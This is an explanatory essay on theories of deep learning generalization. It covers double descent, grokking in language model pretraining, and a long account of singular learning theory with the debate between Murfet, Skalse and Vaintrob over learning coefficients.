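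Double descent fades when engineers regularize their networks, as they normally do. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that the best-tuned penalty on large weights removes the peak completely in certain linear models, and found experimentally that it reduces the peak in neural networks. The kernel formula for lazy networks gives the size of the effect for an example with 100 equal eigenvalues, a target with a power of 1 and label noise with a variance of 0.04. Going from 40 training examples to 99 raises the error from 0.67 to 4.01 without a ridge penalty, but lowers it from 0.66 to 0.23 with the best ridge penalty for each training set.

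A network can also be too small to reach the peak when its dataset is large. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet's million images and thousand classes exactly might take a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally show no double descent.

Jeffares and van der Schaar describe grokking as mostly confined to small algorithmic datasets. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok*, but they point out that this required greatly inflated starting weights. *Omnigrok* also gives a reason for the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Plotted against the norm of the weights, the training loss looks like an L, so any sufficiently large weights fit the training data. The test loss looks like a U,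 so weights that are too large generalize badly. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly and then improve on test data only as its weights slowly shrink. If each step multiplies them by 0.99999, halving them takes about 69,000 steps.

The difficulty with lottery tickets is the computation needed to find them. It takes seven complete rounds of training to cut a network to 21% of its weights, and this makes the eighth round only 38% shorter. Researchers have not found a practical way to identify the tickets beforehand, and modern hardware may gain little from scattered missing weights. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open problems. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that winning tickets probably exist in many networks, but they quote Frankle himself as saying in 2023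 that he did not think people should still be researching them.

Even so, they recommend keeping the three phenomena as test beds for broad theories, since the experiments run on modest computers and the settings are often simple enough to analyze mathematically. Work on grokking also exposed a numerical instability in the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, and led to a more stable replacement.

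A rare phenomenon can be excellent evidence. Feathers almost never fall in a vacuum, but dropping one there lets a physicist separate the effect of gravity from that of air resistance. Predicting how a feather falls outdoors still requires a theory of air resistance. Likewise, a theory of double descent should account for regularized networks. The kernel formula does, because it predicts both the peak and its disappearance under regularization. An explanation of grokking that works only for unusually large initial weights would cover far less of ordinary training.

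### Delayed learning in language models

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 complicates the claim that grokking occurs only in small tasks. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter language model. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code and two kinds of general questions.

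In the original pattern, a network memorizes most of its data at about the same time and later improves on most test questions together. The researchers did not find this pattern. Different texts reached a low loss at different times. But when they matched groups of training texts to groups of similar test questions, they saw the model's scores jump well after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. They call this local grokking.

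Part of this pattern comes from how the groups were formed. Texts were grouped by when the loss settled, and questions by when the answers became consistently correct. Suppose one group of texts settles at step 100,000 and the matching questions settle at step 400,000. A graph of the two groups will show a plateau followed by a late jump even if the texts had nothing to do with the improvement. Matching the texts and questions by similarity makes a connection more plausible but does not establish one.

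"Memorized" also has a different meaning here. OLMoE was trained on most texts only about once, so it could have a low loss on a text before training on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalization. Their better evidence for a hidden change is in how the model routes each text through a selection of its components, called experts. The routes for different texts continued to become more alike after the loss on those texts had settled.

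*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde et al., 2026) studies grammar using pairs of sentences with one small difference that makes only one of them grammatical. Pretraining has no fixed division into training and test data, so the paper bases its comparison on the model's exposure to the short phrases containing that difference. It reports delayed generalization for five grammatical phenomena. After the delay, directions in the model's internal states also predicted better whether a sentence was grammatical.

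These studies suggest that language models can learn some things long after an obvious measure of training has levelled off. They don't show that a large model grokked in the original sense, by fitting its whole training set and then suddenly generalizing. The objection therefore still applies to grokking in that sense, but a theory of delayed learning that happens gradually and piecemeal might be relevant to practice.

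### Double descent without a deep network

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects instead that double descent is not peculiar to neural networks. It also occurs in linear regression, and *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives the exact error for one case. In that case, the label is a weighted sum of D inputs plus noise of variance σ², and each input is normally distributed with variance 1. The model uses only p of the inputs and learns from n examples, taking the smallest weights when several solutions fit equally well.

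Let B be the sum of the squared true weights on the inputs the model uses, and R the same sum for the inputs it leaves out. The expected squared error is then

(R + σ²) (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) if p ≤ n − 2

B (1 − n/p) + (R + σ²) (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) if p ≥ n + 2

and it is infinite in between. With D = 100, n = 40, σ² = 0.04, squared weights that add up to 1, and inputs chosen at random, the formulas give these errors:

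| Inputs used | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.26 |
| 30 | 3.21 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 40 | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

The error peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, and it is lowest when the model uses every input. This example has no first descent, because a few randomly chosen inputs contain too little information to offset the errors they introduce. For 100 inputs, the kernel formula also gives 0.67, since linear regression on these inputs is kernel regression with 100 equal eigenvalues.

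A single training example is enough to show where the peak comes from. Suppose its label is wrong by an amount e. Fitting the label exactly adds an error of squared size e²/|x|² to the weights, where |x|² is the sum of the squared inputs. With one input, x² is so often close to zero that the average of 1/x² is infinite. Ten inputs are very unlikely to all be near zero, and the average of 1/|x|² is only 1/8. More inputs therefore make an exact fit less sensitive to noise.

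Double descent does not require modern networks. Wilson traces it at least to work by Opper and co-workers in 1989, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) describes other early observations in linear classifiers, including some on real data. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that researchers understand "about 95% of double descent". The main remaining question is when fitting noise is harmful, which is still open beyond least-squares regression.

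Wilson reproduces other supposed mysteries with equally plain models. He fits a polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵⁰ and penalizes the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. If the penalty doubles at each power, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁰ is 512 times the penalty on the same coefficient of x. The polynomial gives a simple curve when the data are simple, yet can fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian relative of kernel regression, reproduces the results of the random-label experiments on CIFAR-10. Wilson attributes all of this to soft inductive biases, which favor simple solutions while letting a model represent almost anything.

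Grokking, too, occurs outside neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression, and induced it on algorithmic data by adding inputs that contained irrelevant information. They suggest that it may occur in any model whose search for a solution depends on both error and complexity.

Lottery tickets are harder to reproduce in this way. A linear regression with fewer weights than examples normally has one best solution, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. Drawing new starting weights would therefore not lower the final accuracy, although it did in Frankle and Carbin's experiment.

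The linear explanation of double descent may be correct and general, but it contains neither layers nor learned features. Theories of deep networks and of kernel regression can both produce the peak in test error, so the explanation's success gives no reason to prefer the former. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) connect linear models to networks through lazy training, but warn that learning the features could significantly change the results.

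Wilson considers feature learning a better candidate for what sets deep networks apart. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle can differ greatly in their pixels, yet a network can learn to represent them as similar. It can then recognize angles far from those in its training set, which a method that compares raw pixels can't do reliably. Wilson also mentions mode connectivity, meaning that when the same network is trained twice from different random weights, a path of near-zero training loss usually connects the two solutions. He calls both properties only relatively distinctive, since other methods can learn features too.

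### What shared behaviour can show

Physicists would consider a phenomenon worth explaining even if many systems share it. As a liquid and its vapour approach the temperature at which they become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks as a power of the remaining temperature gap. The power is about 0.33 for many fluids, and certain magnets lose their magnetization with the same power. This agreement, called universality, shows that molecular shape doesn't affect the power, so a simple model that leaves out molecular shape can still give the right value.

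Hastie and colleagues use a similar idea for regression. Their universality hypothesis is that replacing a large model's features with Gaussian ones that have the same variances and correlations doesn't change its error. They confirmed this for one model whose features come from a random layer of nonlinear units. The nonlinearity affected the model's error curve only through those variances and correlations. When the hypothesis holds, theorists can calculate the error without knowing most details of the features.

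The training method may also matter less than people assume. Wilson cites work by Chiang and co-workers, who drew whole sets of weights at random until one fit the training data. These networks generalized about as well as ones trained in the usual way. The method is impractical for large networks, but the experiment suggests that networks can generalize reasonably well without gradient descent.

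Similar curves can have different causes. Belkin and colleagues also reported double descent in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They enlarged a single tree by adding leaves until the test error peaked, then added more trees. The second descent began at this switch, so it does not show that forests and networks share a mechanism. A claim of universality needs both similar curves and a derivation of why the differences between the systems don't matter.

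Universality also applies only to particular quantities. Water and carbon dioxide share the power of 0.33, but their liquid and vapour merge at 374 °C and 31 °C respectively. Those temperatures depend on the molecules, and the theory of the shared power can't predict them. If linear models and deep networks share double descent, depth is not needed to explain the peak. Deep networks do much better than linear models on photographs, and the explanation for that must lie in something the two do not share.

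### A theory of data or a theory of networks

Some researchers think the main thing missing is a theory of data. The commenter on Chan's review called for theories centred on data, and Lillicrap and Kording's argument that training moves facts about the world into the weights also suggests the need for one. In simple models, the same learning method can succeed or fail depending on the data, which supports this view. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), theorists can prove that linear regression predicts almost optimally despite fitting noise exactly, but only under explicit conditions on how the inputs vary together.

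Hastie and colleagues studied the same learner on two kinds of data. If the inputs are independent and have equal variance, and the model includes every relevant one, the lowest error always occurs with fewer parameters than examples. If the inputs are many noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, each added input gives more information about those variables. The error can then keep falling as the model grows, and the best ridge penalty can shrink to zero.

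In the 100-input regression, suppose the squared true weight of the j-th input is proportional to 1/j², and somebody who knows this gives the model the most useful inputs first. The error is then lowest with 14 inputs, at about 0.12, compared with 0.67 for all 100. Belkin, Hsu and Xu call this choice of inputs "prescient". Theorists can calculate its benefit exactly because they specified the data distribution themselves, which nobody can do for photographs or English text.

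Many theories of networks leave aside the question of how networks express the functions found in real data so efficiently. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, mentions this question but says it is not its focus.

However, the data alone can't explain why networks trained on the same examples differ. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a small Inception network was 33 percentage points more accurate on new CIFAR-10 images than a fully connected network, although both could fit the training set perfectly. Even with a complete description of the images, we would still have to work out what each network learns from them to tell which does better. Wilson likewise says it is not entirely clear why neural networks are such an efficient way to learn features.

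He proposes that natural data and neural networks share a bias toward low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. This would explain why transformers have replaced specialized designs for so many kinds of data. But no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and the size of a compressed file gives only an upper limit. The proposal therefore doesn't yet predict the 33-percentage-point gap between Inception and the fully connected network. To predict it, theorists would need a measure of simplicity that distinguishes the two architectures on the same photographs.

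## Singular learning theory as a disputed case

Singular learning theory offers a measure of simplicity that depends on the architecture as well as the data. Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators over about twenty years as a theory of Bayesian statistics. It suddenly became popular among AI safety researchers in 2023, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, recounts in a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Supporters say it makes deep learning less surprising. Its main critics accept the theorems but doubt that they explain the networks people train.

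### The complexity penalty

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one setting of the parameters. It starts with a prior φ(w), which gives a probability density to every setting w. It then multiplies each density by the probability that w assigns to the n training examples, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The outcome is the posterior. The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the total before rescaling:

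Fₙ = −log ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Here Lₙ(w) is the average loss on the examples, and the loss on one example is the negative log of the probability that w assigns to it. Theorists can also calculate a free energy for each region of parameter space, and the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior probability.

For large n, classical statistics approximates the free energy as

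nLₙ(w₀) + (d/2) log n

where w₀ is the best setting and d is the number of parameters. The first term measures how badly the model fits, and the second penalizes it for its size. Watanabe proved a more general formula, which Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, apply to a small network:

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded

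The number λ is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity m is a whole number that usually matters much less.

Neural networks violate the classical formula's assumption that every small change in the parameters changes the function. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. In such models λ can be far below d/2, and it can differ between regions of parameter space.

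The term λ log n comes from the volume of parameter settings whose expected loss is close to the minimum. Let K(w) be the amount by which the expected loss at w exceeds its minimum. After n examples, the posterior weights each setting w by a factor of about e^(−nK(w)), so nearly all the posterior probability is on settings where K is below roughly 1/n. If the volume of settings with K below ε shrinks as ε^λ, the volume with K below 1/n is about n^(−λ), and the negative of its logarithm is λ log n.

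### Two losses with two parameters

Suppose a model outputs ax₁ + bx₂, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct output is always zero. The expected squared error is a² + b². The values of a and b with an error of at most ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1, which equals d/2.

Now put the same two weights one after the other, so that the output is abx. The error becomes a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The best settings therefore form a cross made of the two axes. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with an error of at most ε is

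4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

The factor √ε means that λ is 1/2, and the logarithm means that m is 2.

| Largest error ε | Area for a² + b² | Area for a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

At the smaller error, the second model's good settings cover about 10,000 times as much area as the first's. The point where the axes cross is a singularity, which gives the theory its name. Moving from there along either axis doesn't change the function, but moving diagonally does.

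A lower λ also means better predictions. If a Bayesian learner averages its predictions over the posterior, its expected loss on new data exceeds the minimum by about λ/n. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the classical value of this excess, d/2n, is 10, which is worse than the loss of 2.3 from guessing among ten classes. If λ were 1,000, the excess would be 0.02. When several solutions have equal loss, λ determines which of them the posterior favours. *Patterning* (2026) uses this to study which algorithm a network learns.

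### Phase transitions in a toy model

Suppose one region of parameter space has a higher loss than another but a lower λ. The difference in fit grows in proportion to n, while the difference in penalty grows only as log n. The posterior should therefore favour the simpler region at small n and jump to the more accurate one at some larger n. Theorists call this jump a phase transition.

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction on a toy model of superposition with six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time. The network compresses the six numbers into two and then reconstructs them, computing ReLU(WᵀWx + b). It has 12 weights and 6 biases, for 18 parameters in total. Each input's two weights define an arrow in the plane, and in many of the solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. In the pentagon solution, the network represents five inputs and does not represent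 the sixth.

| Solution | Learning coefficient | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, sixth bias positive | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Each of these coefficients is half the number of directions that change the error. The hexagon has 18 directions, but rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the error, which leaves 17 and gives a coefficient of 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary freely, which removes three more directions, leaving 14 and giving a coefficient of 7.

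The free-energy formula predicted a jump from pentagon to hexagon near 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew ten datasets of each size, sampled parameter settings from the posterior and classified each sample by its number of corners. The hexagon became dominant between 600 and 700 examples. The classification was unreliable below about 400 examples, and they advise against drawing strong conclusions from those results.

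The agreement depends partly on the terms that stay bounded. The loss in the formula is half the squared error, so the hexagon gains about 0.0103 per example and incurs an extra penalty of 1.5 log n, which balance at about 1,010 examples, not 600. Murfet acknowledged to AXRP that the constant term is "not insignificant" at the sizes in these experiments. The coefficients also come from counting free directions, and Chen and colleagues note that simpler techniques are enough in such cases. The experiment confirms that free directions lower the penalty, but it doesn't test the harder mathematics needed for crossings like the one in a²b².

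### Learning coefficients in language models

Nobody can calculate λ for a language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling settings w near the trained parameters w*:

λ̂ = nβ (average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*))

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the loss confines the samples. In a direction where the loss rises as a parabola, the average rise is 1/(2nβ) regardless of steepness, so that direction contributes ½ to the estimate. A direction where the loss rises as the fourth power contributes ¼, and a direction where the loss doesn't change contributes nothing. The estimate is therefore a weighted count of the directions that the data constrain.

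Murfet told AXRP that he had been very pessimistic about estimating λ in large models. The estimates then proved accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived the exact values. For language models, he said, "We have basically no idea". He trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute size. Such changes helped divide the training of a language model with three million parameters into four or five stages, most of them not visible in the loss curve.

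Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for an independent check on estimates of λ. They used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from the Pythia family, whose developers released many checkpoints from training. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. A model with a lower λ should tolerate coarser rounding, because more of the weight settings near it are also good. Over a large part of training, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98).

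This is weaker support than the R² suggests. Both quantities rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily together correlate strongly. The result also matches the derivation only loosely, because the derivation predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values, and not for the number of values itself. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values.

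*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a more basic problem with the sampling in Pythia's one-billion-parameter model. The standard procedure moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the region around the trained network. Confining the samples tightly enough to preserve the predictions made the standard estimate reflect only that confinement.

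They therefore measured the loss around the trained weights directly, for each of the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks, at 154 checkpoints. The task was to close nested brackets correctly, and they had already switched off parts of the network to find the components responsible. At the end of training, estimates of λ ranked the components much as switching them off did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, though they had not identified the responsible components there. λ may thus be a useful guide to which parts of a network matter, but this doesn't establish why the network generalizes.

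### Skalse's polynomial

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't explain generalization at all. He describes a Bayesian learner whose functions are polynomials with five coefficients, built from 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

This model meets the theory's assumptions and is overparameterized. Suppose it is trained on one data point, x = 1 and y = 1. The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit. Skalse claims that the learner is biased toward x⁴, the more complicated function, although most people would guess the constant. He argues that x⁴ has the lower λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. He says the same would happen with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points.

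The ranking is doubtful. Murfet replied that he couldn't tell which function had the lower learning coefficient (λ) without more thought. If the inputs are spread out and each function in turn is the true one, every coefficient of the polynomial contributes ½ to λ, because a product that must equal 0 behaves like a²b² and one that must equal 1 constrains a single direction. Both functions then have λ = 5/2, and the multiplicity term slightly favours the constant.

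Murfet granted the general point anyway, and a model with two parameters demonstrates it:

f(x) = ax² + (1 − a)bx

When a is 1, the function is x² whatever b is, so only one direction matters and λ is ½. The zero function requires a = 0 and b = 0, and near that setting the error behaves like a² + b², so λ is 1. By this measure, the zero function is more complex than x².

In Murfet's view, this doesn't contradict the theory, because λ measures how much more precisely one must specify the parameters to bring an almost correct model closer to the truth, not how complicated the function is in itself. The volume of parameter settings with excess loss below ε shrinks as ε^λ, so each halving of the excess loss requires λ more bits. That number depends on how the model represents the function, and a model can represent an odd function in a way that takes few extra bits to refine.

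Skalse replied that this was his point. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior and its parameter-function map, the rule that turns parameters into a function. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any choice of either. They guarantee that the learner will do well relative to its own inductive bias, but not that this bias suits the world. Skalse goes slightly too far when he writes that the theory abstracts away from the map, because λ depends on it. But the theorems apply whether λ favours sensible functions or silly ones, so someone still has to work out which it favours for neural networks.

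### What Murfet conceded and what he kept

Murfet answered by splitting the puzzle of generalization into two questions. One is how overparameterized models can generalize at all, given that the classical penalty (d/2) log n seems to rule it out. The other is why neural networks in particular generalize well in practice. Both questions fall under the first of the three things an account of deep learning might try to explain.

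He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first question, because λ can replace d/2. It would still need to show satisfactorily whether the limit of infinite data is appropriate, how the Bayesian error relates to the test error of a trained network, and whether the technical assumptions hold. Skalse doesn't dispute this answer but finds the question less mysterious. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some probability to every computable hypothesis, so having many hypotheses is no problem if the prior is good.

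Murfet conceded almost everything on the second question. In 2023, the results specific to networks were exact coefficients for some networks with one hidden layer, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Aoyagi's work on deep linear networks. He called these results far from an answer. Nobody could say what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural". He also accepted that popular posts about the theory had led readers to think it had settled this question, and said he had met people who believed this.

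He kept two claims. The first is that the theory reduces the second question to a more precise one. For a parameter setting drawn from the posterior, the expected loss on new data is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss the model can reach and ν is another of Watanabe's quantities, the singular fluctuation. To explain why networks generalize, one would have to explain why these three numbers are low for networks on natural data. Skalse agreed that this reduction is relevant and not trivial, though he expects more progress from studying the parameter-function map directly. Murfet's other claim is that the theory's value lies mainly in understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge during training. Skalse agreed with that too, and had written in his post that the theory might give a good account of grokking or double descent.

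### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The theorems concern a posterior that changes as more data arrive. Engineers instead train one network by gradient descent, usually on a fixed dataset, so the number of steps changes rather than the amount of data. Applying the theory to training means treating steps as if they were examples, and Murfet told AXRP that no rigorous argument justifies this.

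Skalse, unusually for a critic, doesn't consider this gap important. He argues that gradient descent finds roughly the functions one would get by drawing random parameters until some fit the data, and that changing the optimizer usually affects generalization much less than changing the architecture. Murfet thinks the gap is probably larger than Skalse does. Another commenter under Skalse's post went further and said that only a large difference between the two kinds of learning could explain why networks trained on modular addition sometimes just memorize. Someone replied that a Bayesian learner should also memorize occasionally, since the memorizing solution has some posterior probability. Settling this would require comparing how often each method finds that solution.

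Chen and colleagues trained the toy model of superposition by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting near a solution with four arrows. The loss stayed level for long stretches, at values matching known solutions, and then dropped suddenly. The estimated λ rose with each drop. But the gradient vanishes at these solutions, so training would slow down near them even if the Bayesian theory were irrelevant. The rise in λ would also be expected from deep linear networks, which learn their components one after another.

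The differences between gradient descent and the posterior are more informative. Some gradient descent runs moved from the pentagon to the variant with a positive sixth bias. That variant has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss, so the first two terms of the free-energy formula favour the hexagon at every n. Yet Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon, which is the clearest transition in the posterior. They suggest it may happen with a low probability per step. A high barrier between two regions can stop gradient descent, but it doesn't affect how much posterior probability each region holds.

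Chen and colleagues therefore propose only a one-way connection. Under their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, every transition during training corresponds to a transition in the posterior, but a transition in the posterior need not correspond to one in training. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two. If the hypothesis is right, singular learning theory limits which transitions training can make but doesn't predict which ones it will make. This fits Furman's observation that parity is easy for a Bayesian learner and hard for gradient descent.

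Murfet expects the gap to matter less as evidence accumulates. The learning coefficient λ describes how perturbing the weights changes the loss, which is meaningful however the weights arose. This defends λ as a measurement, but it doesn't help explain which solution training finds in terms of the posterior.

### How much data the formulas need

Watanabe's formula becomes exact as the number of training examples goes to infinity. Skalse objects that generalization isn't mysterious in that limit, because classical theory guarantees that any method that minimizes training error over a class of finite VC dimension will come arbitrarily close to the best function in the class, given enough data. The puzzle is why networks generalize from so little data. A commenter pointed out that the classical bounds are far too loose for real networks, and Skalse replied that he was defending them only where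 there is enough data to outweigh the inductive bias.

He also doubts that singular points dominate the posterior at realistic sizes. The example a²b² shows how slowly they can come to dominate as the error shrinks. The small square around the crossing where both weights are between −0.1 and 0.1 covers 1% of the whole area. It contains 42% of the settings with an error below 10⁻⁶, and still only 69% of those with an error below 10⁻¹². The theorems also assume a smooth (analytic) loss, which ReLU networks don't have.

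Murfet replies that whether such a limit is valid is an empirical question. The formula worked better than he expected with a few hundred examples in the toy model, but he leaves open whether it is useful for language models. This repeats the dispute over log n + 20. *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* reports slow convergence, which counts against extrapolating from one success.

Vaintrob makes the most detailed version of this objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts the Bayesian framework and the theorem, but argues that in models with many parameters the limit may apply only with more data than anyone will ever have. He also points out that the theorem requires an exact singularity. A simple illustration is the loss a² + sb², where both weights lie between −1 and 1 and s is 10⁻⁸. Up to about 100 million examples, b is almost unconstrained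 and the model behaves as if λ were ½. With far more data it behaves as if λ were 1, and the theorem describes only this final value. λ stays at ½ only if s is exactly zero. Tiny imperfections in how a network represents its solution can therefore remove a singularity from the theory while leaving the network's behaviour almost the same.

He grants that worst-case arguments like these are weak by themselves, since many approximations work long before anyone can prove that they should. So he gives two examples in which he thinks the theory actually fails:

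- In modular addition trained on squared error, a mean-field calculation gives the free energy, and experiments confirm it. Each hidden unit draws its weights at random from the same distribution and contributes a fixed amount to the total. That amount comes from a numerical integral and needn't be a fraction, whereas λ always is one.
- When two smaller matrices have to reproduce a large weight matrix taken from a real network, the difficulty depends on the large matrix's singular values, the strengths of its independent components. These fall off gradually, roughly as a power of their rank between 0.3 and 0.5. To apply the theory, one would treat the small ones as zero and the rest as clearly larger, but no gap separates them. Vaintrob reports that the resulting prediction gets even the growth rate wrong.

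He considers the second example especially damaging, though he leaves out much of the mathematics and mentions that the factorization may be a poor model of Bayesian learning in general.

The measurements by Ji and colleagues agree with this picture, although they don't present them as a criticism of the theory. Close to the trained weights, where predictions stay the same, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, and the next correction changed the estimate by a median of 0.032%. For a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature μ contributes

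½ × τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ)

to the estimate, where τ is the inverse temperature, which takes the place of n, and r is the distance over which the samples may spread. Suppose the curvatures are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. Every tenfold increase in τ then brings in one more direction and adds about ½, so the estimate keeps climbing until the directions run out. Ji and colleagues found such a spectrum without a gap. As τr² rose from 10⁴ to 10⁶, the estimate grew roughly as its 0.6th power, or about sixteenfold, where the theory leads one to expect it to level off at λ.

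Defenders can still answer that the estimates are informative. They detect stages of training, and Urdshals and colleagues found that they track how far a model can be compressed. Vaintrob agrees and admires this work. In one of his own results, the estimate tracks the complexity of what a network has learned on modular addition. He objects only to counting these findings as support for the mathematics of singularities, since none of them depends on it. He says he would be happy to be wrong, and hopes that singularities might reappear in some smaller set of variables other than the weights. Ji's measurements cover only one model and one artificial task, so they don't rule out that possibility.

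### From possible to actual

The loss a²b² shows that a model's number of parameters can overstate its complexity, which answers Murfet's first question for at least one model. But the function ax² + (1 − a)bx equally shows that a low λ can go with a strange preference. The theorems apply to both models, so they can't by themselves explain why neural networks resemble the first more than the second.

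A commenter under Skalse's post suggested that data generated by smaller networks should be easier for a network to learn. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data and a network with four is learning them. The learner can split one unit's job between two units in any proportion, or switch the fourth unit off and vary its incoming weights freely. This freedom lowers λ, and the learner wouldn't have it if the data came from a network with four units. Skalse objected that the argument assumes the network's inductive bias matches the world. The commenter answered that it assumes only that small networks describe the world well. That is still an assumption about data, and it can't be derived from the theory.

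Skalse's own explanation has a similar gap. He holds that random parameters produce a function f with a probability of about 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f in bits, so simple functions are exponentially more common. Another commenter showed that general principles give only an upper limit on this probability. One way to describe f is to give the parameter-function map and then say which part of parameter space produces f. If f takes up 1/1,024 of the space, the second step needs about 10 bits. A function whose shortest description is much longer than that can't take up so much space, provided the map itself has a short description. This limits how common complicated functions are, but it doesn't guarantee that simple ones are common, and it applies to polynomials as well as to networks. The evidence that networks come close to the limit is experimental.

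Both accounts therefore need facts about particular architectures and data before they explain why networks work. For singular learning theory, that means knowing λ for the solutions that compete during training. Progress on this is slow. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on λ at singular parameter settings of small networks, where an earlier formula could be far off. Comparing architectures would test the theory more directly. If theorists could calculate λ for the small Inception network's solution on CIFAR-10 and for the fully connected network's, and the first were lower by enough to account for the 33-point gap in accuracy, they would have explained why one real network generalizes better than another.
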